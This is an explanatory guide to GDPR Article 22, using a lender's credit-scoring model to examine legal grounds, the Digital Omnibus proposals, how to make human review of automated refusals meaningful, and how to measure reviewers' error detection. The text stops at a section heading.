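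In the fourth version, the lender buys the score from a credit agency and refuses almost everyone below 40. If the lender's system sends the refusals automatically, they are Article 22 decisions by the lender. The agency's calculation is also an Article 22 decision, because the lender draws strongly on the score. Each company then needs its own exception, and the applicant can ask the agency to explain the score. Having a clerk confirm the refusals would not take either decision outside Article 22.

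The result changes if the agency's score is only one of several things the lender considers. Suppose 40% of people with a low agency score still get a loan because of their income or their history with the lender. It is then hard to say that the score plays a determining role, and the agency's calculation is probably not a decision. If the lender combines these factors in its own model and refuses loans automatically, its refusals are still Article 22 decisions. The agency cannot tell from its own data how lenders use the score, so it has to ask them regularly, because a change in a lender's practice can make the agency's scoring unlawful.

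If the lender instead buys scoring software and runs it itself, with the vendor as a mere processor, the decisions are the lender's alone.

### Signs of a wrong classification

The most familiar sign of an automated decision is that people always follow the output of a tool labelled "decision support". The label may come from the vendor's brochure or from a contract clause saying the customer makes all the decisions. SCHUFA made much the same argument, but the CJEU looked instead at what happened to people with low scores.

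Reversal rates, read with care, can show whether officers are actually reviewing refusals. The lender refuses 36,000 applications a year, about 1,800 of them by mistake. If its officers reverse none of these refusals, they are not reviewing anything. A reversal rate of 3% or 4% is more ambiguous, because it could come from good officers who miss some mistakes or from poor ones who reverse cases at random.

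Checking the workflow is often a quicker way to tell whether a decision is automated. For example, a loan refusal may go out automatically unless an officer objects within 24 hours. Officers may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to justify every departure from it in writing. They may be unable to open the applicant's file, or may need a manager's permission to approve a loan that the system advises against. If the same letters would go out at the same time even if the officer were off sick, the officer has no part in the decision.

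An organisation that avoids calling its system profiling is also unlikely to have gone through the rest of the test properly. Çapkurt describes an investigation of Amsterdam's municipal algorithms by the court of audit, the city's independent auditor. The city maintained that three of them, including one for detecting illegal subletting, involved no profiling. The auditor concluded that they did, and suggested that officials and suppliers disliked the term because it sounded negative.

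A classification can also become wrong later. Officers who examined every file in January may be confirming most refusals unread by autumn because applications have doubled, and the lender may then be taking Article 22 decisions without an exception that permits them. The lender should therefore repeat the test when volumes, staffing or the model change, or when somebody finds a new use for the score. If the sales department uses old scores to decide which existing customers may raise their credit limit, those are new decisions that the loan officers have not reviewed.

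## Choosing a legal ground for a fully automated decision

A decision covered by Article 22 needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2), which are necessity for a contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. The CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA judgment that both are required.

An exception under Article 22 often has a matching legal ground under Article 6. A lender that relies on the contract exception will usually also rely on Article 6's contract ground, which includes steps a person requests before signing. Consent can serve as both the exception and the ground. A public authority whose automated decision is authorised by law will normally rely on a legal obligation or a public task as its Article 6 ground.

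Legitimate interest, the Article 6 ground that companies use for much of their work with AI, has no matching exception in Article 22(2). European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains that a controller relying on this ground must show case by case that it pursues a defined interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it. A lender may be able to train its model on past loans on this basis, or compute a score that a loan officer then weighs. But it cannot use legitimate interest to justify a refusal that nobody reviews, however good its reasons are. Controllers overlook this when they record one Article 6 ground for the whole system without also checking Article 22(2).

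### Necessity for a contract

The lender must show that it needs to assess applicants in order to lend, and that it needs to do so without human involvement. The first is easy to show because any sensible lender checks whether applicants are likely to repay, but the second is much harder.

Under the Article 29 Working Party's test, automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The Working Party accepted that large numbers can matter, giving the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant applications by computer. The CJEU took a strict view of a related question in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned Facebook's use of data for personalised advertising under Article 6. The court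 held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to something integral to that contract. Mentioning the processing in the contract does not make it necessary.

The contract exception suits services whose customers want an immediate answer, such as a car-sharing app that checks a driving licence at three in the morning. It is also easier for the controller, which needs no separate declaration from the customer and does not risk her withdrawing partway through, as she could with consent.

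The contract exception usually fails because the controller treats automation as necessary when it is only cheaper. Announcing automated decisions in the terms and conditions doesn't make them necessary. The exception also doesn't cover everything a company does with its customers. In its 2019 guidelines on online services, the EDPB doubted that monitoring customers to prevent fraud is generally necessary to perform a contract with them, so a lender that automatically blocks accounts on suspicion of fraud should look for another exception.

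A credit agency faces a further difficulty because it normally has no contract with the people it scores. The exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough. It would still have to show that the bank needs a score that is fully automated and almost entirely determines the outcome.

### A law that authorises the decision

The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has a narrower rule that lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if it grants what the customer asked for, or if it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment and offers human review when it doesn't pay in full.

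A good law authorising fully automated decisions spares each controller from proving necessity on its own, and the legislature has to set out the safeguards in public. But controllers tend to read authorisation into laws that only give them a task. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, obliges lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. It also gives consumers a right to human intervention when the assessment involves automated processing. This is a weak basis for a lender to claim authorisation. The legislators plainly expected automation, but the directive covers assessments with and without a human decision-maker, and a duty to assess does not authorise lenders to leave people out.

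The national law may also be incompatible with the GDPR. SCHUFA could cite a German provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it complied. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court and added that a national law under this exception must respect the principles in Article 5 and the grounds in Article 6. If the provision is incompatible, SCHUFA has no exception to rely on and its decision is prohibited.

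### Explicit consent

Consent must be free, specific and informed, and under Article 22 it must also be explicit. The applicant must expressly agree to the automated decision itself, for example by ticking an empty box beside a sentence that describes it. Submitting the application form is not enough. The lender must be able to prove the consent and let her withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier decisions unlawful, but the lender can't rely on the withdrawn consent for later ones.

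In principle, consent is the exception that most respects the individual, since some people prefer a quick answer from a machine. It fails when they have no other way to get the service. If a lender rejects everyone who doesn't consent, applicants must consent or go without the loan. A human route that takes six weeks or carries a higher interest rate is hardly better. In the *Meta* judgment, the CJEU expected the company to offer people who refuse an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. That ruling concerned a social network, and a lender should be wary of charging for human review, which may be the only careful look an application gets. Employers have the weakest case for relying on consent, because job applicants are rarely in a position to refuse.

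### The minimum safeguards

For fully automated decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least three separate safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to give her view, and a chance to contest the decision. If an applicant can send a letter but nobody with any authority reads it, she has been able to give her view but has had no human intervention. An applicant who can speak to a sympathetic employee but cannot get the refusal reopened has no means of contesting it.

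The controller must provide the intervention itself, so the lender cannot simply refer applicants to the software vendor or an outside ombudsman. The Working Party held this reviewer to much the same standard as one who acts before the decision, and wanted the reviewer to consider anything the person adds. It also told controllers to provide a simple way to use these rights, such as a link in the message announcing the decision.

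"At least" means a risky decision may call for more, such as regular checks for discrimination. Under recital 71, automated decisions of this kind should not concern children. The Working Party advised that, as a rule, controllers should not rely on the exceptions for children, though it did not read the recital as an absolute ban.

### Sensitive data

A controller cannot rely on the contract exception alone for an Article 22 decision that uses sensitive data. Article 22(4) allows such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the controller needs suitable safeguards in either case. Sensitive data here means all the special categories in Article 9, including ethnic origin, sexual orientation and trade union membership.

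A lender can run into Article 22(4) without asking anyone about their health, because the bank transactions its model processes may include payments to a fertility clinic, union dues or gifts to a mosque. In 2022 the CJEU held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data count as sensitive if they reveal such facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. The consumer credit directive goes further and bars sensitive data from creditworthiness assessments altogether, so a consumer lender shouldn't rely on consent. It has to remove such payments before the model processes the data, and check that no other variable acts as a proxy for them.

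### The Commission's proposal and what the Council made of it

The Digital Omnibus would make the contract exception easier to use. Article 22 currently opens with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, followed by the exceptions. The Commission's November 2025 proposal instead sets out when a controller may take such decisions. It keeps the three conditions but adds that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken by other means.

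EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The formal difference is small, since a controller that meets none of the conditions would still be breaking the law. But courts interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might interpret a list of permitted cases more broadly. The added words on necessity matter more than this change in structure.

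In the Council, where the member states negotiate, February's first compromise text appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Presidency, the member state chairing the talks, told delegations that it had also considered the joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS for its second text, according to a Council note.

Yet the idea appears again in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in the draft of 21 May. Recital 38 describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions, and says that a controller may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could also make it. Where several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

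EDRi's finding and the May draft are compatible if the Council gave up rewriting the article and kept the main point in the recitals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticised this pattern across the GDPR changes because recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but don't bind as its articles do. A recital of an amending law is also easy to miss because, as European Law Blog points out about a different clause, it will not appear in the consolidated GDPR that most people consult.

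The Council had planned to agree its position in June, but a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. It reached agreement on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* links to the text, document ST 14756/26. Summaries of the mandate by Society for Computers & Law and Lewis Silkin concentrate on other matters and do not show whether recital 38 kept its May wording. A controller that wants to plan around the clarification should check Article 22 and recital 38 in the mandate itself.

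Parliament has no common position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the position in February 2027, and only then can Parliament and the Council negotiate the final text. Until they adopt that text and it takes effect, the 2016 version of Article 22 applies. The AI Omnibus, adopted in June 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

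### Whether the change is a good idea

The Council's stated reason for the clarification is legal certainty. Read literally, "necessary" could make the contract exception useless, because a loan officer with enough time can decide any application that a computer can. A company that fears this reading may add a clerk who confirms every decision, which costs money and protects nobody. The other reason is cost. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers all its parts, so we can infer little from it about Article 22.

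The legal certainty argument is weaker than it looks, since the Working Party never required human decisions to be impossible. The employer in its example, who had tens of thousands of applicants, could in theory have hired more recruiters. The clarification would mainly help controllers for whom human review is practicable but expensive, which are the cases where the necessity test now has some effect. Under the May wording, the controller would compare automated methods only with each other, not with human decision-making.

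In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb also objects to the procedure, complaining that the Commission chose a fast track without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. It mainly criticises a different clause, Article 88bis, which would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI. That clause could help the lender train its model, but it would not add a fourth exception to Article 22.

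### The lender's choice under both versions

Under current law, the lender in the example will find it hard to defend its 3,000 automatic refusals as necessary for a contract. Officers could examine them all in 750 hours a month. At an assumed €40 an hour, that would cost €30,000, or €3 for each of the lender's 10,000 applications. The lender would need a better reason than saving €3 per application, such as lending at shop tills, where customers need an answer within a minute.

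The 7,000 approvals are easier to defend. These applicants get what they applied for, and having an officer read their bank statements first would be hardly any less intrusive.

The lender could ask for consent to automated refusals. An honest question would be, "If your score is too low, may our computer refuse you at once, or should a loan officer look at your application first?" Most people have little reason to choose the computer, though some will want a quick answer so that they can try elsewhere. Suppose a third of the low-scoring applicants choose the computer, and the model is wrong about them as often as about the others.

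| How the lender handles the 3,000 low scores | Officers' hours a month | Mistaken refusals an officer sees beforehand | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers examine every case | 750 | 150 of 150 | Not an Article 22 decision if the review is real |
| Applicants choose, and a third take the instant answer | 500 | 100 of 150 | Lawful today if the choice is real |
| The computer refuses everyone, relying on the contract | 0 | 0 of 150 | Doubtful today, much easier to defend under the May wording |

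The hours leave out reviews that applicants request afterwards, which the lender must offer in the second and third cases.

If the May wording became law, the lender could no longer lose the argument just because it could have hired five officers. It would still have to consider other models, and should use one based only on income and repayment history if that predicts defaults as well as one that uses every bank transaction. Its duties under Article 22(3) and (4) and the consumer's right to human intervention under the credit directive would remain. But the 150 people refused by mistake would deal with an officer only if they asked to.

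The lender shouldn't dismiss its officers based on a draft. Even if Parliament agrees its position in February, the lender would be sending out 3,000 legally doubtful refusals a month during the negotiations, and the final text may not include the clarification.

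## Setting up human review that has real influence

The lender could keep its loan officers and have them look at refusals before the letters go out. This takes the refusals outside Article 22 only if the officers really influence the result, which depends on how the lender organises their work. Data protection authorities have published four documents that help with this.

The Dutch AP consulted on its draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in spring 2025 and published the final version in July. The document offers questions and examples for designing a review process, under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP says time pressure and an unclear system can spoil a review. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*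 (2025), the final version calls for reviewers to have manageable workloads and genuine authority to override the system.

The EDPS's September 2025 paper on human oversight covers twelve mistaken assumptions, each with a real case. In May 2026, the EDPS turned the lessons into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The shortest of the four documents, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish authority (AEPD), covers four things about the reviewer: the authority to change the outcome, training, independence and diligence, and the means to do the job.

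None of these documents is binding. The EDPS says that its checklist is not a formal compliance test, and the AP says that not every question fits every process. The AP soon applied its guidance in an August 2025 letter to the Dutch tax administration, which had reported human involvement in the decisions behind more than three-quarters of its 100-odd selection tools. In the attached explanation, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the AP replied that the tax administration must still find out whether that involvement is meaningful. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders an official, the decision may still count as solely automated.

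### Which refusals the officers review

The simplest rule is that an officer reviews every refusal, but the lender may prefer to focus on the cases where a person is most likely to find a mistake. Suppose 900 of the 3,000 monthly refusals have scores from 30 to 39, and 100 of the 150 mistaken refusals are among them, including that of the nurse who scored 31 after her years abroad. Reviewing only these 900 would take less than a third of the work and could catch up to two-thirds of the mistakes. But nobody would look at the other 2,100 refusals, so they would still be Article 22 decisions and would need an exception.

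Sampling has the same legal weakness. The EDPS accepts that reviewing a representative sample of decisions may be the only practical method when volumes are very high. But it notes that reviewers then usually look at decisions that have already taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no help.

The lender also can't rely on the model to flag difficult cases. According to the EDPS, a system that detects high uncertainty may not refer the case to a person unless someone has built in a rule for that. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when income records contradict the claimant's declaration. The lender could write similar rules for applicants whose bank statements contradict the credit agency's data, or who have less than a year of credit history. Even if officers review every refusal, such rules can send the hardest ones to the most experienced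 officers.

### When the officers see the score

People hold on to the first piece of information they get, which is called anchoring. The AP warns in *Meaningful Human Intervention* that an assessor who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file with that label in mind, and that even a risk score shown in red can suggest guilt. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The EDPS therefore suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

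A loan refusal can wait ten minutes, so the lender can hide the score from the officer until she has written down whether she would lend. But if only refusals reach her desk, she knows the score was below 40 without seeing it.

As a partial remedy, the AP proposes mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The lender could add 150 applications a month that scored 40 or more. The officers would then no longer be certain that the model had rejected a given applicant, but they would be right about 95% of the time if they assumed it had. A fully blind review would need a roughly even mix, which would double the work. It is still worth hiding the score in every case, so that the officer forms a view before learning how low it was or what lowered it. The lender can test the officers' judgement properly by giving them an even mix on a few days a month.

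After that, the officer should see how many applicants with similar scores default and which factors counted most, because a score of 31 means little on its own. The EDPS checklist includes plain-language summaries and confidence scores, which give the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse. The same could happen at the lender in the nurse's case. "No recent credit history" is a clear and true reason, but it is exactly what the model misjudges. The screen should therefore also show the officer what the model had no data on, such as the nurse's years abroad.

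### What the officers know that the model doesn't

An officer who sees only the data the model used can do little except repeat its calculation less accurately. In *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the AP says assessors should be free to consider other information, including what the person affected adds, and that without this freedom the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of its examples, an algorithm treats a very high amount as fraud, but a person notices a misplaced comma. In another, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that he was at the dentist.

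The lender's officer needs to be able to call the nurse, read her employment contract and look at her foreign bank statements. If an applicant sends proof that he paid off an old debt, the officer needs a way to correct the entry in the lender's system. Otherwise, the same mistake will appear in his next application.

The AP notes that people may find a request for more documents unpleasant, and that the further investigation can itself affect them significantly. The officer should therefore ask for more documents only when they could change the decision.

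The EDPS also wants the screen to mask sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need. This is often compatible with the demand that reviewers consider everything relevant, if the lender thinks about what each fact is needed for. If an applicant's income fell for three months because he was ill, the officer needs to know that the fall was temporary, but not the name of the clinic on his bank statement. Masking also makes it harder for her to hold his religion or nationality against him. Where a hidden detail might matter, the lender can let the officer open it and note why.

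The officers must also understand roughly how the model works. The AP suggests testing whether they know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, and how often the algorithm is wrong. It cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that requires the controller to train and instruct staff so that they do not accept the results uncritically. The EDPS recommends showing trainees actual failures, because research has found that this reduces automation bias. The lender could use the nurse's file for this. Some decisions, for example in medicine, need more expertise than one person is likely to have. For these, the AP suggests a team of subject specialists and colleagues who know the algorithm.

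### Authority to disagree with the model

The AEPD's example of missing authority is a prison officer who receives a judge's decision on an inmate's parole, based partly on an algorithm's prediction that he will reoffend. The officer can read the prediction but can't change it or the judge's decision, so her involvement does not count. The lender's officers need the power to grant the loan themselves. The EDPS recommends including the power to override in the task description.

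Reviewers with formal authority can still have little influence in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every correction, a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves", and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Targets also weakened review in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2016 and 2019 and matched tax and welfare data to find overpayments. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but management measured them by volume, and many notices went out without a proper review.

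Reviewers' loyalty to their company may weaken human review, even without threats or targets. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The AEPD adds that an organisation that has invested in an automated system may not want anyone to question it.

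If one of the lender's officers approves the nurse's loan against the model's advice and the nurse defaults, the lender records the loss under the officer's name. If the officer wrongly confirms the refusal, the nurse borrows elsewhere and nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake. An officer who thinks about her career will therefore confirm the refusal, even in a company that never punishes anyone.

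To correct this, the lender has to change what it records and how it judges its officers. Officers should write the same short note whether they confirm or depart from the model's recommendation, so that agreeing is not the easier option. When officers approve loans the model would have refused, the lender should judge those loans as a group and expect some to default, as some of the loans the model approves do. It should also look for mistaken confirmations as hard as it looks for bad loans. The AP says that the controller must be able to judge the quality of the intervention, but that assessors should not have to fear punishment for an honest mistake when they go against the algorithm.

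### Twelve minutes a case or two

The AP gives no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. The AEPD only gives an example of an impossible workload, in which a reviewer who has to check 100 hundred-page reports a day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

The AP recommends testing the process with the assessors before the algorithm goes into use and measuring how long they need. Suppose the lender finds that they need an average of 12 minutes a case, not the 15 it had assumed. Reviewing the 3,000 monthly refusals then takes 600 hours. An officer has about 120 hours a month for reviewing after holidays, training and meetings, so the lender needs five officers. Each reviews 30 cases a day, which takes six hours. At €40 an hour, the reviewing costs €24,000 a month, or €8 per refusal.

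Review time can vary from case to case around the 12-minute average. If 1,000 of the refusals concern applicants who plainly don't qualify, for example because they have no income, two minutes each may be enough. That leaves 17 minutes for each of the other 2,000.

At two minutes a case, one reviewer could handle the month's refusals in 100 hours for €4,000, deciding about 150 cases a day. In two minutes she can read a summary and look at the score, but she can't compare the bank statements with the agency's data, call the applicant or wait for a document. If the lender's own procedure requires these steps, the timestamps will show that she skipped them. The lender could argue that she concentrated on the doubtful cases, but then she would have had even less time for the rest. The lender would find it hard to convince an authority that a person made the decisions.

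Five officers is the minimum, however. The 150 added applications take another 30 hours. If a second officer checks every tenth refusal, that adds 60 more, bringing the total to 690 hours, and the lender needs a sixth officer.

Busy months are more dangerous than a low budget because the standard of review can drop without anyone deciding to lower it. If refusals rise by 20% before Christmas, five officers with 600 hours between them have only ten minutes for each of the 3,600 cases, and less if someone falls ill. The EDPS checklist includes setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks while they review. Cases above the maximum then have to wait, and a manager has to choose openly between slower answers and more staff. The lender still can't keep applicants waiting for long, so it should train some staff from other departments in advance to help with reviews.

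Even with enough time, reviewers get tired of the same task. The EDPS recommends rotating them between tasks and giving them breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. The AP suggests having them decide some cases without the algorithm, so that they keep the skill they need to disagree with it.

### Second reviewers and the power to stop the system

The EDPS wants more than one person to independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. Taken literally, this might include every loan refusal, which would double the lender's 600 hours. But the EDPS accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower, so the lender can reasonably double-check all of its most serious decisions, such as closing an account on suspicion of fraud, but only a sample of ordinary refusals.

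The second reviewer can receive a colleague's decision and confirm or challenge it, which suits cases where there is time to reflect. Alternatively, both reviewers can judge the case separately without knowing each other's view. The EDPS explains that this avoids the influence of the first opinion. Separate judgement is clearly better for the lender's samples, because an officer who sees a colleague's signature as well as the score has another reason to agree.

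The lender must also decide in advance who has the final say when reviewers disagree with each other, or when an officer disagrees with a high-confidence model output. The checklist includes a documented procedure for resolving these disagreements, if necessary by senior management. If the manager in charge always sides with the model, the officers will learn that they have no real authority.

Sometimes a fault affects many cases at once. An officer might notice that six applicants have the same debt on file, with the same date, and that all six say they never had it. She could correct all six cases, but the credit agency has probably sent faulty data about many more people. The EDPS wants operators to be able to pause the whole system in such situations without fear of reprisal, which it calls "stop-the-line" authority. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to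 standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A stop button is useful only if the lender can handle the consequences of pressing it. Without the model, officers would need 2,000 hours a month to assess all 10,000 applications at 12 minutes each, but five officers have only 600 hours. The lender should therefore decide beforehand which applications may wait, what to tell the applicants, and who may restart the system after which checks. Otherwise a manager will discover these problems only when someone wants to stop the model, and will be tempted to let it run.

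### When an applicant asks for a review

Like the Working Party before it, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens holds human review on request to much the same standard as review before a decision. In its letter to the tax administration, it uses the term "meaningful human intervention" for both.

For the lender, a workable procedure could look like this:

1. The refusal tells the applicant that a computer decided, gives the main reasons and contains a link and a phone number for requesting a review. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the AP regards explanations partly as a means of using this right, so the reasons must be good enough to argue with.
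2. The applicant can say what she thinks is wrong and add documents, but she doesn't have to. A request that says only "please look at this again" is valid.
3. The lender records the date and passes the case to an officer with the power to grant the loan. If an officer has already reviewed the case, a different one takes it.
4. The officer reads what the applicant wrote, checks disputed data with their source and decides the application afresh. She does not ask merely whether the model followed its rules, since it nearly always will have.
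5. The applicant receives the new decision, with reasons that respond to her arguments, and learns that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.
6. If the officer finds a mistake, the lender corrects the data and looks for other applicants with the same problem.

Article 12 normally allows a month to reply to a request, which is often too long for a loan applicant. The AEPD points out that human intervention is of little use when a decision takes effect before anyone can act, as when a passenger can't board a flight. An applicant who is about to lose a house or a car to another buyer is in a similar position. The lender should aim to reply within a few days and handle urgent requests first.

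The procedure for requesting human review must be easy to find. A lender that receives almost no requests should not conclude that its applicants are satisfied, because they may not have found the link. Recording why people request a review also helps the lender improve the model. The EDPS recommends using their feedback when retraining or updating the system.

### Reviewing every refusal or only on request

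Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refused applicants ask for a review each month, including 50 of the 150 whom the model refused by mistake. Each review takes 20 minutes because the officer has new arguments and documents to read. The lender needs 100 hours a month for these reviews, the same as for the two-minute review of every refusal.

| | Officers review every refusal for 12 minutes | One officer confirms every refusal in 2 minutes | Officers review on request only |
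|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' hours a month | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistaken refusals that get a careful look | 150 of 150, before the letter | Hardly any | 50 of 150, after the letter |
| Article 22 | Does not apply if the officers have real influence | Probably applies, though the lender acts as if it did not | Applies |
| What the lender needs | A legal ground under Article 6 | The same as for review on request | A legal ground under Article 6, an exception under Article 22(2) and the safeguards in Article 22(3) |

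The two-minute review is the worst choice. It costs as much as review on request, catches fewer mistakes and probably means the lender is taking Article 22 decisions without having arranged an exception or told applicants about their rights. Lenders may still end up with it because it looks cautious on an organisation chart.

Offering review on request does not remove the need for a valid exception, and the lender may not have one for its 3,000 refusals. The AP told the tax administration the same about profiling, which public authorities cannot justify merely by offering human intervention after the decision. Review on request works best for applicants who chose the instant answer and gave explicit consent, because they knew what they were getting and can still change their minds about the result.

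The right to human intervention under the consumer credit directive applies even if officers have reviewed every refusal, so a consumer lender must still handle requests. If the officers do their work well, fewer requests should have merit, and the second review will usually take less time because the file contains the first officer's notes.

### The difficulties that remain

In *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP summarised, without names, the responses to the Dutch consultation from public authorities, companies, foundations and researchers. Some respondents said that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in a way people can understand, as with machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. In its draft, however, the AP had written that techniques in development might provide enough insight.

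Whether a person can check an opaque model depends largely on whether she could do the task without it. Loan officers assessed applications long before lenders had scoring models, so they can judge whether the nurse is likely to repay even if they can't trace how the model arrived at 31. They won't always be right, but they have a basis for disagreeing with the model. If a system is supposed to detect future fraud from thousands of weak signals, a reviewer has no comparable basis and can only choose whether to trust it. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. A lender that could use one with little loss of accuracy would make its officers' work much easier.

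Respondents also pointed out that algorithms produce images, texts and scenarios as well as scores. Much of the procedure above assumes a number and a threshold. If a program instead writes a one-page summary of an applicant's finances, the officer can't hide it until she has formed a view, because she works from it. She can check whether each sentence is true, but she won't notice a fact the program left out. Respondents mentioned a related weakness, that people concentrate on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing. The only real protection is to give the officer the original documents and the time to read them, which removes much of the saving that made the summary attractive.

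Respondents also worried that organisations might blame reviewers for mistakes, which often result from wider choices such as buying an unsuitable system. They warned that a reviewer's involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. One respondent wanted larger organisations to put a senior person in charge of the whole process. The EDPS checklist calls for an analysis of the underlying causes of each failure. If a loan officer misses a mistake on her fortieth case of the day, the lender should first examine her workload.

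An organisation that buys its AI system from an outside company remains responsible as controller, so it needs to raise any obstacles to human review before signing the contract. For example, a lender's software may always show the score first or prevent officers from correcting data. Article 14 of the AI Act will help once the postponed rules apply, since it obliges providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight.

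The AP's summary does not mention cost, which is probably a company's first concern. Spending €24,000 a month to check refusals is hard to justify to shareholders when 95% of them are correct, especially if the officers also reverse some of the correct ones. But part of the model's savings comes from skipping this work, and a lender that can't afford careful review still has the other options, such as asking for consent or using the model only to approve loans and leaving the rest to officers.

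Human review cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch the errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. The providers assumed that oncologists would notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

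The EDPS doesn't say how many reversals are too many. Few reversals may mean that officers aren't checking refusals carefully, and many may mean that the model is unfit, so the lender should set a limit before it starts using the model, when nobody yet has an interest in the answer. It should also check whose refusals are being reversed. If officers reverse the refusals of 40 people returning from abroad every month, those 40 are getting their loans late, and others like them are being wrongly refused when officers are busy. The lender should then stop scoring such applicants and send them straight to an officer until it has a model that can assess them.

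## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The lender's officers may have enough time, the right documents and the power to grant a loan, and still miss most of the 150 mistaken refusals each month. The lender therefore has to test its officers' work. The EDPS checklist includes periodically reviewing performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them to management. It doesn't explain how to calculate these indicators or set target values for them.

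### Three rates

The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, which the lender can calculate from its records. The error detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they change for the worse. To calculate these two rates, the lender must know which refusals were mistaken, and it normally doesn't.

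The override rate shows only the maximum number of errors the officers could have caught. If they reverse 30 of 3,000 refusals, the rate is 1%. Even if all 30 reversals are right, they have found only 30 of the 150 errors, or 20%. If half are right, they have found 10% and have also lent to 15 people whom the model had correctly refused.

A higher override rate proves little more about whether reviewers catch errors. Three teams could each reverse 150 refusals, or 5%, matching the number of errors, yet differ in how many of those errors they caught.

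| Team | Mistaken refusals caught | Correct refusals reversed | Error detection rate | Wrongful override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 120 | 30 | 80% | 1.1% | 60 |
| Average officers | 75 | 75 | 50% | 2.6% | 150 |
| Officers who reverse at random | 8 | 142 | 5% | 5% | 284 |

Without any review there would also be 150 wrong decisions, so the average team changes who gets a wrong decision but not how many people do.

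The rate at which reviewers adopt AI errors also depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance and adopted a wrong suggestion in 12 of them, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its errors. That is still a good result, and the 10% figure is the one to compare with other reviewers.

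### Planting errors in the queue

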